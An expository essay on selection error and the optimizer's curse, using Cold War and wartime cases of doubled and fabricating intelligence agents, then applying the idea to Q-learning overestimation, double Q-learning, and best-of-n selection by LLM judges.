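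In the adversarial form, someone with different goals causes the measure to fail. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the planner's measure is its goal plus an error X, and the planner will select cases in which the measure is high. The adversary knows this, so it selects beforehand for cases in which its own goal multiplied by X is high. The adversary's goal need not be related to X across all possible cases, but X tends to be large in the cases that reach the top of the planner's list. There the adversary's preferences coincide with the planner's errors, so the planner, by selecting for a high measure, also selects for what the adversary wants.

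They also distinguish adversaries who already had their own goals from people whom the planner's incentives have turned against it. They call the second case the cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A doubled operative is an example of the first case, and a fabricator is an example of the second, because a planner that pays for impressive reports gives people a reason to invent them.

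Evidence about the regressional form is a weak guide to the adversarial one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how AI models' results change when the models optimise an imperfect score, but it explicitly excludes adversarial manipulation. Models at the time were too weak for such manipulation, and the paper advises caution in extrapolating its results to models capable of it.

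The 5 percent in the example may change in response to what the planner does, through a mechanism called adverse selection. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains it with used cars. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At a price of 1, only cars of quality up to 1 are for sale. Their quality averages 0.5, so a buyer values them at 0.75 on average and refuses to pay 1. The same happens at any lower price, so no cars are sold even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

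An intelligence service that can't tell which of its 44 outstanding operatives are honest faces a difficulty similar to the car market's. If it offers all of them less money and protection, honest people who run real risks may leave, while the opponent wants its own people to stay on almost any terms. If half of the 19 honest ones left, the controlled share would rise from 57 to 72 percent. Akerlof similarly counts the loss of honest business as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what the cheats take.

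### What keeps the argument within limits

The argument above depends on the opponent being able to produce outstanding records more easily than honest operatives can. If only 2 percent of controlled operatives had such a record, the same share as among honest ones, the planner would learn nothing about loyalty from it, and the chance of control would stay at 5 percent. Harmless truths earn a high rating only if the planner mistakes them for valuable ones, and revealing valuable truths harms the opponent. In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little lists costly signals and verifiable information among the reasons people believe someone who is trying to persuade them.

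Frankel and Kartik note that manipulation loses no information under a standard assumption in economics, which is that better candidates always find it easier to improve their records. The best candidates then still end up with the highest records, and the planner can infer how good each candidate is. The assumption is least plausible for doubled operatives, because an opponent that already holds the secrets may find it easier to supply them than an honest operative does to obtain them. How much the opponent will give up depends on what it hopes to gain, which the planner usually doesn't know.

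There are also some outcomes the opponent can't influence. Suppose 80 percent of honest operatives and 10 percent of controlled ones would pass an independent check. Among the 44 with outstanding records, about 15 honest and 2 or 3 controlled operatives would pass, so the chance that an operative who passed is controlled would fall from 57 to 14 percent. That figure assumes that the opponent can't influence the check, and a planner that is wrong about this will be falsely reassured.

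Of the 44 outstanding operatives, 19 are honest and the opponent controls the other 25. A planner that distrusted every excellent record would get rid of those 25 but also lose the 19 most successful honest operatives, and the opponent would still control another 25 operatives with ordinary records.

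## What the history of doubled and fabricating agents shows

If an opponent controls some of a service's operatives, the controlled ones should be most common among those the service rates highest. Checking this against history would require knowing whom the service could choose from, why its favourite looked good, and which evidence the opponent couldn't influence. It would also require ruling out simpler reasons for misplaced trust, such as wanting a story to be true, protecting a career or not bothering to check. No well-known case meets all these requirements, and in several well-known cases selection explains little of the misplaced trust.

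### Cuba and East Germany

On 6 June 1987 Major Florentino Aspillaga Lombard, a Cuban intelligence officer posted to Czechoslovakia, drove an embassy car to Vienna and turned himself over to American diplomats. According to Anderson and Van Atta's *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* and another newspaper column of the time, he told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s had been working for Fidel Castro. Their CIA sources said that these spies' false reports had reached Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan.

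Published counts of doubled operatives differ mainly because they measure different things. Brian Latell, a retired CIA analyst who interviewed Aspillaga in 2007, put the number at four dozen, according to MercoPress' *Fidel Castro an unchallenged master-spy, admits veteran CIA analyst in a book* (2012). Coffey (2012), reviewing Latell's book *Castro's Secrets* for the CIA's journal, gives "more than four dozen". Cuban television revealed 27, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*, a news report on an article by Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA. Cuba chose to show those 27 after Aspillaga defected, so the figure is a minimum and doesn't conflict with four dozen. The Free Beacon also spreads the four dozen over 40 years, which can't be right, because Castro had been in power for only 28 years when Aspillaga defected.

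None of these counts includes the total number of CIA recruits. If "nearly every" meant 95 percent, the CIA would have had about fifty recruits, but they would have served at different times over more than two decades.

A former American counterintelligence expert doubted Aspillaga, telling the Miami Herald in September 1987 that he sounded "more like a cop" than a major counterintelligence officer and might be misleading the United States. But Cuba soon confirmed much of his story. A month after he defected, its state television began a series that showed American officials picking up bags and leaving electronic gear in the woods outside Havana. Ten people then told reporters how they had fooled the CIA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim*. They were poor witnesses in some respects, accusing the CIA of spreading dengue fever, for example, based only on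 their CIA contacts' questions about health on the island. Still, Cuba would have found it hard to fake both the films and the names and dates that convinced Anderson and Van Atta's sources at the CIA.

These ten people looked useful. They included an official of the Bank of Cuba, officials from the sugar and trade ministries, a tuna boat captain and an airline cabin inspector, and several had met the CIA abroad, in countries including Spain, India and Japan. One of them, Eduardo Leal, said that the CIA had given him a medal and a diploma at the suggestion of its director, William Casey. If so, the CIA had chosen to honour a member of a network in which nearly everyone worked for Castro.

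All ten said they were already working for Cuban intelligence when they first met the CIA. But Cuba had reason to present its most loyal people, and Aspillaga said others had changed sides later. Another defector told Latell that when the Cubans learned whom a CIA officer was interested in, they would reach that person first. So the CIA was often choosing from candidates Cuban intelligence had already picked.

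According to Fischer, every operative the CIA recruited in East Germany was working for the Stasi, the state security ministry. Markus Wolf, the East German spymaster, wrote in his memoirs that by the late 1980s not one CIA operative in the country was genuine. He had identified a CIA officer in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans, and sent that officer doubled operatives. Two other Stasi officers, Klaus Eichner and Andreas Dobbert, said they had detected every CIA operation in East Germany.

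Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, and Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, supported the main claim. Gates said that doubled operatives in Cuba and East Germany had duped the CIA, and Inman said the problem had lasted over 20 years. They had less reason to exaggerate the failure than retired spies, who have reason to boast, or Fischer, who had once sued the CIA, claiming it had mistreated him for criticising its handling of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow. Fischer went too far when he said that from 1961 to 1989 all the CIA's intelligence on East Germany was what Wolf wanted it to know. The United States also had satellite photographs and intercepted communications.

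### Why the CIA believed the whole network

In the mixed pool described earlier, where the opponent controlled 5 percent of the operatives, an outstanding record raised the chance that an operative was controlled to 57 percent. If the opponent controls 95 percent of the pool, the same record raises the chance only to 99.8 percent. If it controls everyone, down to the lowest-rated operative, as the Stasi did in East Germany, the record makes no difference. Selecting operatives by their records can therefore explain why the CIA might have given a medal to one Cuban and not another, but not why it believed the network.

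Selection might have favored controlled agents earlier, when the CIA was deciding whom to recruit. Suppose a candidate sent by the opponent was 25 times as likely to be recruited as an honest one, the same advantage as in the mixed pool. For 95 percent of the recruits to be controlled, 43 percent of the candidates would still have to come from the opponent. That is possible if most candidates were volunteers. The Free Beacon reports that in its Soviet operations the CIA had little success approaching people directly and depended on "walk-ins", who offered their services. The KGB, the Soviet security service, could therefore supply candidates itself.

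A police state can also take over a network that begins mostly honest. Suppose a service recruits 100 operatives, of whom the opponent controls five. Every year the opponent catches a quarter of those still honest and persuades half of them to work for it. After ten years there are about 5 honest operatives left and about 50 controlled ones, so the opponent controls around 90 percent of the network. This can happen even if the service favours no one, as long as it goes on assuming that its operatives are as honest as when it recruited them.

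With hardly any honest operatives left, few reports contradicted the false ones. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, drew on experimental psychology to note that people are more confident in a small amount of consistent evidence than in a larger amount with some inconsistencies. An opponent that runs the whole network can provide that consistency. Heuer added that it is hard to prove that such a bias was the main cause of any particular historical mistake.

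Latell blamed neglect. "We grossly underestimated the Cubans," he said, because nobody imagined that "little Cuba" could run a world-class service. But a service's small size or newness was a poor reason for confidence. Cowden points out in *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II* that America's own wartime intelligence agency was running doubled operatives when it was only a few years old. Latell also reports that the United States arrested only four Cuban spies between 1959 and 1995, but more than 40 between 1998 and 2011. Underestimating Cuba would explain why the CIA didn't look for deception, regardless of which operatives it preferred.

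Fischer put more of the blame on careerism. His best evidence comes from the Soviet Union, where Ames had betrayed the CIA's real operatives and the KGB could pass a mixture of true and false information through people it controlled. In 1995 the CIA admitted that since 1986 it had issued 35 reports based on doubled operatives and 60 more from sources it suspected Moscow of controlling. According to Fischer, the CIA kept running operatives it knew were false, and the division responsible covered up the loss of the real ones. Officers who knew that a source was false kept it for reasons other than a misleadingly good record, and the officials who read the reports were the ones deceived.

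The CIA defended itself by saying that even controlled operatives had supplied some good intelligence. That may well be true, but in 1981 Heuer had described the same argument as a way for officers to keep the impressions they had formed from a source who turns out to be under hostile control.

### Garbo and the German network in Britain

During the Second World War, Britain controlled every significant network that the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, had in Britain, much as Cuba later controlled the CIA's agents there. StrategyPage's *How Russia Put The XX To The U.S* (2016) exaggerates when it says that Britain turned every intelligence operative Germany managed to infiltrate. Britain executed more than a dozen captured spies, and another spy, Jan Willem ter Braak, lived unnoticed in Cambridge for months before killing himself in 1941.

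The Abwehr's most trusted source in Britain was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. Pujol hated the Nazis and had offered to spy for Britain, but the British turned him away. In 1941 he offered himself to the Abwehr in Madrid, pretending to admire Hitler. He told the Germans that he was going to England, but he went to Lisbon and made up his reports from a guidebook, reference works and newsreels. In one, he claimed that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. Britain brought him to London only in April 1942, after realising that the Germans believed him.

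Pujol was a fabricator before he was a doubled operative. The Abwehr trusted him before any British officer was choosing true reports to build up his record, so British skill can't explain how that trust began. The Germans could have checked his claims about Britain against published information, or asked someone who knew Glasgow.

With his British handler, Tomás Harris, Pujol later invented a network of 27 sub-agents. On the night of the Normandy landings in June 1944, he sent a true warning, timed to arrive too late to be useful. Three days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans kept strong forces near Calais for weeks, and awarded him the Iron Cross. It is hard to tell how much his report influenced the decision to keep them there, because many German commanders already expected an attack at Calais and Britain was also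 faking the radio traffic of an entire army group in south-east England. Heuer argues that strengthening what a target already believes is much easier than changing it, and that deceptions that do this seldom fail.

Selection helps to explain Garbo's prominence among the doubled operatives. He reported more, and more vividly, than most of them. Britain was also reading the Abwehr's encrypted messages, so it knew which operatives the Germans believed and could put more effort into them, in effect choosing the same ones the Germans had.

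The optimizer's curse doesn't explain why the Germans kept trusting a doubled operative whom the British were trying to expose. Heuer takes this story from John Masterman, who chaired the committee that oversaw the British deception. The British wanted the Germans to catch one operative so that they would trust the others more, but however blatantly the operative behaved, the Germans refused to believe it. If they had merely overrated this person because of a lucky or faked record, such strong evidence should have changed their minds. Their refusal looks more like motivated reasoning, or like handlers protecting themselves. Garbo's handler in Madrid, Karl-Erich Kühlenthal, owed much of his standing to the network, and because he had Jewish ancestry, he had more to fear than most officers from losing that standing.

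### The radio messages from the Netherlands

The Germans deceived Britain in a similar way in the Netherlands. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), which sent people and weapons into occupied Europe, parachuted operatives in to work with the Dutch resistance. In March 1942 the Germans captured an SOE radio operator, Huub Lauwers, and made him continue transmitting. He left out his security check, an agreed mistake that would have shown SOE he was free. SOE noticed it was missing but carried on. Over the next year and a half it sent more than fifty people to places where the Germans were waiting, and most were later killed.

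The agents SOE sent to the Netherlands were loyal, and the Germans seized them as they landed, so judging character better would not have prevented the disaster. The dangerous choice was where to send the next group. The Dutch network confirmed deliveries and asked for more, so it seemed to be growing, and SOE kept adding to it. An organisation that sends more resources wherever reports are favourable will make the same mistake even if it has no favourites among its people.

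Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, became suspicious because the Dutch messages had too few errors. Operatives in other countries coded their messages by hand, often in fear or in bad light, and some messages arrived so garbled that London couldn't decipher them. According to his memoirs, this never happened with the messages from the Netherlands. If one honest message in ten was indecipherable, the chance that fifty in a row would all be decipherable would be about half a percent.

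Marks's check was a good independent one because it relied on something the Germans had not thought to imitate. It would have stopped working if they had added mistakes at the usual rate. His account is hard to confirm, since he published it more than fifty years later and presents himself in it as the man who had seen the truth. The missing security checks are less open to this doubt.

In August 1943 two captured operatives, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from prison and eventually got word to the Allies of what was happening. The Germans used a captured radio to warn London that the two men were now working for the Gestapo, and the British locked them up for a time when they reached England. Because London trusted the radio, the Germans could use it to discredit the evidence that could have exposed it.

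Some people in the Netherlands later suspected that London had deliberately sacrificed the operatives as part of a larger deception. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry after the war found no evidence of this and blamed serious mistakes. SOE acted as it did mostly because it neglected its own safeguards, and probably in part because it was reluctant to admit that it had lost a whole country's network.

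### Reports made for sale

In the early Cold War, Western services badly wanted information from behind the Iron Curtain but had very few operatives there. Some émigrés from Eastern Europe sold them genuine information, but others ran what intelligence officers called paper mills, which combined newspaper stories, refugees' gossip and invention into reports from supposed secret networks.

Selection probably mattered more here than in Cuba or East Germany, because the services were buying from a market that mixed honest and false reports. An honest émigré could report only what his contacts had seen, while a paper mill could find out what buyers paid for and produce more of it, so the mill's reports would tend to fit the buyer's questions better. Paper mills also sold similar material to several services, which could mistake two copies of one invention for independent confirmation when they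 compared reports. Nobody seems to know how many reports of each kind the services turned down, so we cannot tell whether they preferred the false reports or merely received many of them.

### Curveball

Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and said Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. Between January 2000 and September 2001, a branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment by American intelligence agencies, relied mainly on these reports for its claim that Iraq had mobile production plants. After the war, investigators found no evidence that the plants existed.

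The United States had hardly any other sources to compare him with. Three other people had each supplied a single report on mobile facilities. One recanted in October 2003. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. About 97 percent of the reports therefore came from one man, and analysts did not choose him for having a better record than many other sources. If selection played a part, it was earlier, when Western officials were questioning Iraqi exiles, because an exile with nothing dramatic to tell wouldn't have filled a hundred reports.

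Analysts believed him largely because his account was detailed and technically sound. American contractors built his design and found that it worked, and images showed that some of the buildings he described existed. These checks tested whether his story was possible, and a trained engineer could invent a possible story. Suppose a truthful engineer would pass them 95 percent of the time and a lying one 80 percent. If he was equally likely to be truthful or lying before the checks, passing them would raise the chance that he was truthful from 50 percent to only 54 percent.

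Satellite images provided one check on Curveball's story itself. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services noticed that the images showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used. American analysts set this aside because it didn't fit the rest of his account. They suspected Iraq, rather than their source, of deceiving them, and suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure put up for that purpose.

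Other warnings were less direct. An American who met Curveball in May 2000 thought Curveball had a bad hangover, and was surprised by his excellent English because the Germans had said he didn't speak it. By early 2001 his handlers were calling him "out of control". In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that much of his reporting was probably true but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service handling Curveball said privately that Curveball might be a fabricator, but that the service would deny this in public.

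The division chief passed this on but didn't think it was very important, because he assumed that the case for biological weapons had other support. At a heated meeting on 19 December 2002, one of his officers argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball, but the CIA's main analyst on the subject defended him and won the argument. The CIA's director, George Tenet, and his deputy, John McLaughlin, both later said that nobody had told them of serious doubts before Colin Powell used the claims at the United Nations in February 2003, though the division chief remembered warning them both.

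Whoever was right, the doubts became milder as they moved up the organisation, but the claim did not. If each of three levels of management always passes on a claim but passes on a doubt about it only half the time, the person at the top always hears the claim but hears the doubt one time in eight. This is also selection, but of the evidence about a source the service has already accepted.

Several parts of the story have simpler explanations. Curveball wanted asylum and became less helpful after he received permission to stay. The branch that distributed his reports saw its job as only passing them on, and left analysts to judge whether he was reliable. The report from the exile group's fabricator reappeared in official assessments two months after the warning notice because nobody had attached the notice to the original report, so analysts had to remember it. Heuer describes experiments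 in which people held on to impressions even after learning that the evidence was false, but bad record-keeping would have been enough to let this report back in.

Motivated reasoning best explains the wall. The agencies had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War and were determined not to repeat the mistake. They read both the presence of evidence and its absence as signs of hidden weapons. Afterwards, concerns about careers and politics probably delayed the correction. By the end of October 2003, CIA analysts working in Iraq had concluded that Curveball's reports were "all false", but the CIA didn't formally withdraw them until May 2004. Some analysts said managers worried about how a retreat would look. The CIA's inspector general also mentioned that managers wanted to finish the search in Iraq and question Curveball in person before disowning him.

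German officials told the Los Angeles Times in 2005 that they had made clear they could not verify what Curveball said. The newspaper noted that the presidential commission that investigated the failure had interviewed neither him nor the Germans, and that he still insisted he had told the truth. In 2011 he admitted to the Guardian that he had made the story up.

### Yuri Nosenko and the opposite mistake

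A service can also distrust an honest source. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, contacted the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected in early 1964. He said the KGB had taken no operational interest in Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union before assassinating President Kennedy. The claim was so convenient for Moscow that it aroused suspicion. Anatoly Golitsyn, an earlier defector, had also warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. The CIA held Nosenko in isolation for about three years. It later cleared him and hired him as a consultant, although Tennent Bagley, one of his first handlers, never accepted that he was genuine.

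In March 1964 a CIA memo described the useful intelligence Nosenko had produced as "practically nil" and argued that a man in his position should have supplied more, which was a reason to doubt him. This assessment was wrong, and nobody had asked any of the three people in the CIA's clandestine service who had the experience to judge what he had supplied.

His defenders pointed to the espionage cases that the FBI had developed from his information and to his many leads to KGB operatives in other countries, and argued that Moscow would never have sacrificed so much. Those who believed in a master plot, however, took the value of his information only as a sign of how large the coming deception must be. Suppose an officer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a defector is false. If 70 percent of genuine defectors would supply leads that good but only 10 percent of false ones would, such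 leads should lower the officer's estimate to 36 percent. But if the officer assumes that false defectors would supply them just as often, the estimate stays at 80 percent, however many leads turn out to be true.

Nosenko's accusers were right to consider that an opponent may build up trust with true reports, but they set no limit on how much true information it would give away. Heuer suggests that theories of deception are attractive because they give an orderly explanation for events that may have been accidents or mistakes, and because intelligence officers tend to regard detecting deception as a sign of sophistication. He cites Nosenko's case as an example of how almost any evidence can be made to fit such a theory.

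The extent of the harm this mistake caused is unknown. A later CIA study of Nosenko's treatment barely covered the FBI's part. Its investigators also lacked the time to examine in depth how the case had affected other operations against the Soviet Union, and the people they consulted about this disagreed. Even with more time, they would have struggled to count the genuine volunteers the CIA had turned away, because a rejected volunteer sends no reports that could later prove the CIA wrong.

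### Known cases are a selected sample

These cases are famous because something went badly wrong. Heuer noted that deception attracts historians and the public while its absence does not, so people who judge its frequency by recalling examples will probably overestimate it. Suppose an opponent controls ten of 100 networks. If half of the controlled networks become famous but only one in twenty of the honest ones does, the famous cases will include about five controlled networks and four or five honest ones. Just over half of the famous networks would be controlled, compared with a tenth of all networks.

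Some highly rated sources were genuine. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, was among the CIA's most valued operatives of the Cold War, and the Soviet Union executed him for spying. A fair test of whether the best-looking sources are the most likely to be controlled would have to include people like him. It would need a service's ratings of all its operatives, made before anyone knew which were loyal, and a reliable list of those the opponent controlled. East Germany comes closest to providing such a list, because the state collapsed and its officers talked. But if the Stasi really controlled every operative there, there are no honest ones whose ratings can be compared.

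The sample may also be biased the other way, because the most successful deceptions are never discovered. If Aspillaga had not defected in June 1987, a historian using the CIA's files would have counted nearly all of its recruits in Cuba as honest.

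## Selection error in AI systems that choose among their own options

In most of the historical cases, the people who trusted the wrong source also had careers to protect, hoped for a particular outcome or had skipped checks. None of this applies to a program that learns by arithmetic, and researchers can often work out the true value of every option it rates. They have therefore measured selection error much more exactly in software than anyone could in an intelligence service.

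### Q-learning and the highest of many noisy values

Q-learning, a method from 1989, trains a program by trial and error. For each action in each situation, the program keeps an estimate of the total reward that will follow. After taking an action, it moves the estimate for that action towards a new figure:

new figure = reward just received + γ × highest estimate among the next actions

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The program doesn't know the true values of the next actions, so it uses the highest of its own estimates.

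Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a program that picks the action with the highest estimated value will be too optimistic about it, even when its errors average zero. Suppose n actions are equally good, and the error in each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and +ε. The highest estimate is then too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With five actions, that is two-thirds of ε. Since equally good options are the worst case, Thrun and Schwartz expected more trouble in robot navigation, where several directions are often about equally good, than in games with few good moves.

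A planner that chooses once incurs selection error once, but in Q-learning the error accumulates because each estimate feeds into the estimate for the step before it. If all the actions are equally good and every update adds fresh noise, the overestimate settles at γ/(1 − γ) times the excess from a single choice, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.95, the overestimate is 19 times that excess.

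Thrun and Schwartz considered an unfavourable case in which a program had to learn a path of 60 steps, with five possible actions at each step and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. They calculated that the program could be expected to fail unless the error bound ε was below about 0.009. They also simulated a robot steering around an obstacle towards a goal. In one of the less successful versions, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

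*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tested Q-learning on roulette. The program could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or leave the table with nothing. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the program should leave. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different learning rate reduced this to about $9.60, which would still have kept the program betting. Each bet leads back to the same table, so each update to its value included the highest of 171 noisy estimates. This inflated all the bets almost equally, rather than only a few lucky ones.

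### The double estimator

Van Hasselt's solution was to choose the action with one set of estimates and value it with another:

1. The program keeps two sets of estimates, A and B. Each new experience updates only one of them, at random.
2. To update A, the program finds the next action with the highest estimate in A.
3. It then uses B's estimate for that action in place of A's.
4. To update B, it swaps the two sets.

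This is sample splitting, repeated at every step, so a lucky error in A doesn't inflate the value taken from B. The program can still use all of its experience when it decides what to do, by averaging A and B.

However, the double estimator can underestimate the value of the best action. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and an estimate from all the data has a standard error of 1. The higher of the two estimates averages 1.20, which is 0.20 above the value of the best action. If the program splits its data in half, the standard error in each half rises to 1.41, and A's higher estimate belongs to the worse action 31 percent of the time. Overall, B's estimate of the chosen action averages 0.69, which is 0.31 below the value of the best action.

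B's figure is still a fair estimate of the value of the action that A picked. The missing 0.31 is regret, the value lost when A picks an action that isn't the best. When the actions are all equally good, there is no regret, and the double estimate is right on average. This is nearly true in roulette, where van Hasselt found no significant underestimation and the values settled much faster than with ordinary Q-learning.

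Under standard conditions, both methods reach the correct values if the program stores each value separately and has unlimited experience. The error in the $22 bets therefore came from limited experience, but 100,000 rounds had not been enough to remove it. Later researchers found the same overestimation in neural networks that learn to play Atari games, and the double estimator improved play in several of the games.

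### Choosing among sixteen programs

Many AI systems now use best-of-n, which means generating several answers with a language model and keeping the highest-rated one. The rater is often also a language model, called a judge. A judge may be lenient, accepting too many wrong answers even when each question has only one candidate answer. Choosing the highest-rated of several answers can add to this error.

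In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, 1,920 in total. The same model then judged each program without seeing a correct solution. Zhou also ran every program through unit tests, which check automatically whether it gives the right outputs, but did not show the judge the results.

With one program per problem, the judge has nothing to choose between, so any gap between its verdicts and the test results comes from its general leniency. In this case, 27 percent of programs passed the tests, and the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher. When the judge picked from 16 programs, the gap grew to 58.8 points, so selection added about 39 points. Of the programs it picked, 29 percent passed, which was hardly better than average.

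These figures imply that the judge accepted at least one program for about 88 percent of the problems, and that at most a third of its picks from the accepted programs worked. Unlike the errors in the roulette example, these errors are not pure chance. A judge that misses a mistake in a program may miss it every time, so running it again won't necessarily help. Each extra candidate also adds another chance of a mistake that the judge can't detect.

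Zhou had other models judge the same 1,920 programs, some under both a strict and a more lenient instruction. The table shows the gap in percentage points when each judge picked from 16 programs.

| Judge | Strict instruction | Lenient instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.2 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −10.6 | 72.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −9.4 | 15.5 |

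A large gap in this table doesn't necessarily come from selection. In a related test on the same problems, Llama with the lenient instruction accepted 97 percent of the correct programs and 92 percent of the wrong ones. At those rates the gap would be about 66 points even with a single program, so selection accounts for only a few of the 72 points. With the strict instruction, Llama accepted no wrong programs and only 10 percent of the correct ones. It rejected so many correct programs that the gap stayed negative even when it could choose from 16.

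One of Zhou's changes, which made the judge commit to its own solution before assessing a program, separates the two causes more cleanly. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced the gap with a single program to zero, because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out. When it picked from 16 programs, a gap of 22.7 points remained. The judge was right on average but still greatly overestimated the program it picked, which is the optimizer's curse in its original form.

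Committing first made the gap slightly worse for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Zhou's judges were all small models, with at most 14 billion parameters. A smaller test on competition mathematics, with Ministral-3-8B judging its own answers, also produced a gap of 34.8 points, but nearly a third of the answers were unreadable.

### Judges that agree overall but choose badly

Picking from 16 programs raised the pass rate by only two points, even though Zhou's judge accepted correct programs far more often than wrong ones. One possible reason is that the judge mostly distinguished easy problems from hard ones. That would make it look accurate over the whole set but wouldn't help it choose between two programs for the same problem.

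Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found this pattern in a larger test, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, with four answers to each prompt. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The correlation between its scores and existing reference scores was 0.47 over all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

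The difference arose because 74 percent of the variation in GPT-5's scores, and 81 percent of the variation in the reference scores, came from differences between prompts. GPT-5 and the reference largely agreed on which prompts had drawn good answers, but that agreement doesn't help a system choose among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for a random pick. Its choices achieved 21 percent of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random picking.

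Ties were part of the problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score about two-thirds of the time. In one of Landesberg's examples, four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the system picks at random and gets 0.74 on average.

Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly. Ties fell from 60 to 4 percent, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21 to 61 percent. These figures looked better because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer. In a stricter test with four answers and a full set of comparisons, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

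Five other judges scored the answers to a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

All five models did worse within a prompt, but GPT-5.2 did much better than the others, so this weakness is more severe in some models than in others. The reference scores only approximate true quality, and may favour a judge with similar preferences.

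Leniency can't explain these poor choices, because a judge that adds ten points to every answer still picks the same one. When Landesberg rescaled the judges' scores to match the reference scores better without reversing their order, the overall correlation rose by about 23 percent on average, but the choices hardly improved. The experiment therefore measures regret, not how far the judges overestimated the answers they picked.

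A planner could make the same mistake with operatives. If some ports are much easier to work in than others, a rating system may predict results well across all ports but barely distinguish between two operatives in the same port. A test that includes obviously bad candidates would hide this weakness. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at telling the good answers apart.

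### Judging research reports

A planner relying on reports has to assess long documents whose faults may be small. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested whether judges could detect such faults in the work of AI agents that search for information, reason through it in steps and write a report. They had a language model insert one fault at a time into records of this work, such as a faulty reasoning step, a misused tool or an unsupported claim. Two people checked each altered version. The researchers counted a judge as right only if it scored the original strictly higher than the altered copy.

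The researchers tested 14 judges. GPT-OSS-120B did best on faults in reasoning, with 45.7 percent. GPT-5.3-Codex did best on faults in tool use, with 54.5 percent, and on faults in final reports, with 47.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 got 19.3, 53.0 and 35.0 percent, respectively, on the three kinds of fault. A result below 50 percent isn't necessarily worse than guessing, because a tie counted as a failure. Many judges probably gave both versions the same score because they hadn't noticed the fault.

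Wang and colleagues then had the judges pick the original from a group that included four to seven faulty versions. Accuracy fell, especially when the judges compared full records of the agents' work instead of just the final reports.

Some of this drop is unavoidable. If scores were pure noise with no ties, the original would beat one faulty version half the time but would come first among six versions only one time in six. The drop shows that accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to accuracy on a longer list, but it doesn't prove that judges assess a report less well when there are more rivals. Leniency again doesn't contribute to the drop.

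Judges did better when they assessed one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning faults rose from 37.1 to 55.7 percent. But judges were better at noticing some faults, such as a report drifting off topic, when they saw the whole text.

### When a system rewrites its own instructions

Some AI systems try to improve themselves by proposing several changes to their own instructions, testing each on a set of questions, and keeping the best one if it scores higher than the current version. They then repeat the process from the new version. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied tasks with known correct answers, which a fixed rule can mark. There is no judge who could be lenient, so only the chance selection of test questions can make a change look better than it is.

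Their formula for the average amount by which the best of K changes overstates its gain is:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ + c

- σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, and combines real differences between the changes with errors specific to each.
- h² is the share of the variance σ² that comes from real differences, like the weight a in the shrinkage formula.
- κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, or 1.03 for four changes.
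- c is the average error that all the changes share because the system compares them with the same current version on the same questions. It is zero if the questions are new.

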